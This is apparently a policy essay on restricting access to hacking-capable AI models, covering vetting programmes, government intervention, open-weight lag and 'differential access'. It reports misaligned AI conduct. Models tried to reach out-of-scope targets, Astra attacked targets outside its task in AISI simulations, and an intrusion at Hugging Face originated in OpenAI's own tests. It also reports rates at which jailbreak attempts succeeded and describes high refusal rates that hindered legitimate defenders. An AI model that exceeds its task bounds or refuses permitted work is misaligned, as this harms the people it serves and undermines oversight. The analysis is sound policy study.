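Removing a model's filters doesn't remove its own tendency to refuse requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. OpenAI therefore trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95%. The two versions differ mainly in how readily they comply. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some security tasks, but the original did better on ExploitBench within the usual 300 turns and on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

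Anthropic has been stricter with its strongest models. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* reports that each organisation invited to join Project Glasswing in June had to pass a security check. Security professionals can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to do legitimate work that the safeguards on its public models would otherwise block.

### What followed from Astra's "Critical" rating

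OpenAI sorts its models by the harm they could do. A model rated "High" for cybersecurity can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give real help with complex intrusions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the next level, "Critical", as the ability either to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, important systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

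On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model to receive it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and also found two zero-days. In a separate test led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. These are OpenAI's own results, but AISI also found Astra far ahead of Sol in tests on simulated networks.

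OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with its hacking skills restricted. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI said that Blue users would get the same access later. At the end of November, most Blue users were still waiting. OpenAI advised them to use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, or Astra with its standard safeguards.

GPT-6 Cyber, which followed in November, also has the Critical rating, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released it to a limited number of Red customers, with more monitoring and stricter account security than before.

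### When the government decides

Governments can overrule developers on who gets access to a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company offer it again to a limited group of government-approved organisations. Citing national security, it also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Anthropic was still negotiating over a third model, Fable 5, when Axios reported these steps.

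The limits on GPT-5.6 were brief, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But they showed that a defender can pass a company's checks and still lose access to a model because of a US government decision. This also matters outside the United States, because OpenAI lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of its models.

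### How long the head start lasts

Restriction gives defenders an advantage until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, most likely by downloading an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lag the most capable models by about four months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. Astra was released in September, so open-weight models should match it between January and April 2027, which fits the forecast by Haigh of the NCSC.

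Four months, or about 120 days, leaves defenders little slack. Suppose the maker of the X-ray program gets a new model on the day of its release, spends 30 days searching the program's code, and then spends 45 days confirming the flaws and writing patches. Those two figures are invented for illustration. If a hospital then takes 43 days to install the patches, the median that Verizon found for flaws on CISA's list, the whole process takes 118 days. If the maker had to wait 90 days for access, as many Blue users have for Astra, the process would take 208 days and use up almost all of a seven-month lead.

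Repairs often take longer in practice, as Verizon's patching figures and the backlog in open-source projects show. A head start of four to seven months therefore gives a well-staffed software maker time to fix its worst flaws, but is too short for most organisations that depend on its software to install the fixes.

In the earlier formula, the head start keeps attackers from finding more flaws while it lasts and gives defenders time to speed up repairs. While only defenders have the strong model, the attacker's chance of finding each flaw (a) stays at 0.05 and the defender's (d) is 0.6. If defenders fix half of what they find in time, attackers can use 35 of the 1,000 flaws. Once attackers have the model too, that number rises to 140, as in the earlier example, or to 104 if the extra months let defenders fix 80% in time. Without faster repairs, restricting the model mostly delays the increase.

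The lag measures how long the best open-weight models take to catch up, and a given criminal group may take longer to make good use of them. Other attackers may not have to wait, because they could steal the restricted model, trick it, or pass the vetting. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of tricking Astra at least once. OpenAI's filters and monitoring are meant to catch the attacker before that happens.

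Vetting has been less demanding than it sounds. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for flaws as a hobby, joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others "as bad or worse". Two hours later, it had found a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Justicz reported the flaw, and the Debian Project, which maintains the code, released a patch.

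### Whether restriction slows attackers or defenders more

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at AISLE, opposes most restrictions but states the case for them well in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. She says elite government hackers already have advanced skills, so the concern is how many more people could carry out sophisticated attacks if a model supplied the expertise. Restriction can limit that number for a while and raise attackers' costs, even if it does not stop the most determined.

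Vetted access has also helped protect real systems. OpenAI reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used its models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes blocked attacks it had already observed. This is good evidence that giving defenders access is useful, but it doesn't show that restricting other people's access was necessary. VulnCheck found that the number of exploited flaws did not grow in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't settle the question either, because attackers may not have needed better tools.

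Baloo objects that the same skills serve attack and defence, so restrictions hurt security teams more than their opponents. Defenders face budgets, procurement rules and staff shortages that attackers rarely do. She compares the policy with American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

That comparison is only partly convincing. Anyone with a textbook could write encryption software, but training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so restricting one can delay attackers by at least a few months. Baloo gives no figures for how much each side loses. Her employer, AISLE, also has a commercial interest in her argument, because its system does not depend on any one model and becomes more attractive when access to frontier models is uncertain.

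Other evidence supports her on how restrictions hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models. Hugging Face's responders turned to a Chinese open-weight model for this reason while investigating the July intrusion. Approved users still face limits, since OpenAI warns that some safeguards stay on even for Red users. Astra's monitoring can also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Such interruptions would be a serious weakness in an agent guarding a hospital at night.

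Defenders who are left out altogether lose more. Mosk found that firms with Mythos Preview disclosed about twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have. Only "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, though limited access does less harm than it seems to if the makers of the most widely used software are included. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Cost is an obstacle even for approved users. Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploits.

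The subsidies do not reduce defenders' dependence on a few companies, and may increase it. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and even a paid contract does not guarantee approval. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access and told them to reapply, without promising to restore it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks whether AI companies should choose who joins such partnerships. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that attackers have capable models too, and to treat reliance on a handful of AI suppliers as a risk to manage, which is sensible whether or not one supports restriction.

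### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a general version of this approach, which it calls "differential access." The approach has three levels. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous ones to everyone except a small number of vetted users. At every level, they would try to leave defenders better off than attackers.

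Much of this is sound. It treats access to each ability as a separate question, so a tool that checks backups could go to every hospital while one that writes browser exploits could go to only a few. OpenAI's tiers follow a similar pattern.

The scheme is easiest to apply to separate tools. A general model combines all of these abilities, so the developer has to sort the requests, and many of them, including Justicz's, would look the same coming from an attacker. Filters can detect obviously criminal requests, but for dual-use work the developer has to rely on knowing who is asking. Differential access therefore depends on how good the vetting is, and stricter vetting excludes more of the small organisations that most need help.

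If a cheap public model in a good harness can find most of the flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital loses little by being refused Astra. Axios reports that AISLE's system found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. The two may not have searched equally hard, but defenders without access to a frontier model can clearly still have useful AI. Restriction hurts defenders most in the jobs where frontier models are furthest ahead, such as proving that several minor bugs add up to a serious one.

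### The risk from the developer's own system

Vetting customers addresses the danger that a malicious user could misuse Astra, but not the other danger OpenAI identifies, that the model could take harmful actions nobody asked for. This can happen before a model has any customers, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own tests. Brockman writes that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities.

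OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whatever the company plans to do with it afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also treats developing and testing such models as a risk in itself.

Newer models may be better behaved. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, with tempting targets placed around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, 10,000 runs would still produce about seven violations. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so a good score on a similar test may be weak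 evidence of how it would behave in a different situation. Astra, which never tried to reach the targets in OpenAI's test, attacked targets outside its task in more than a quarter of runs in AISI's simulations.

Restricted access can add to this danger because vetted users run the models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that this carries extra risk of both misuse and misaligned behaviour. It advises customers to keep security agents away from sensitive working systems and the open internet, and to have another system review the agents' riskier actions. A hospital that follows this advice can safely use a model to test a copy of its X-ray program, but it will need different precautions before letting the same model repair servers its doctors are using.
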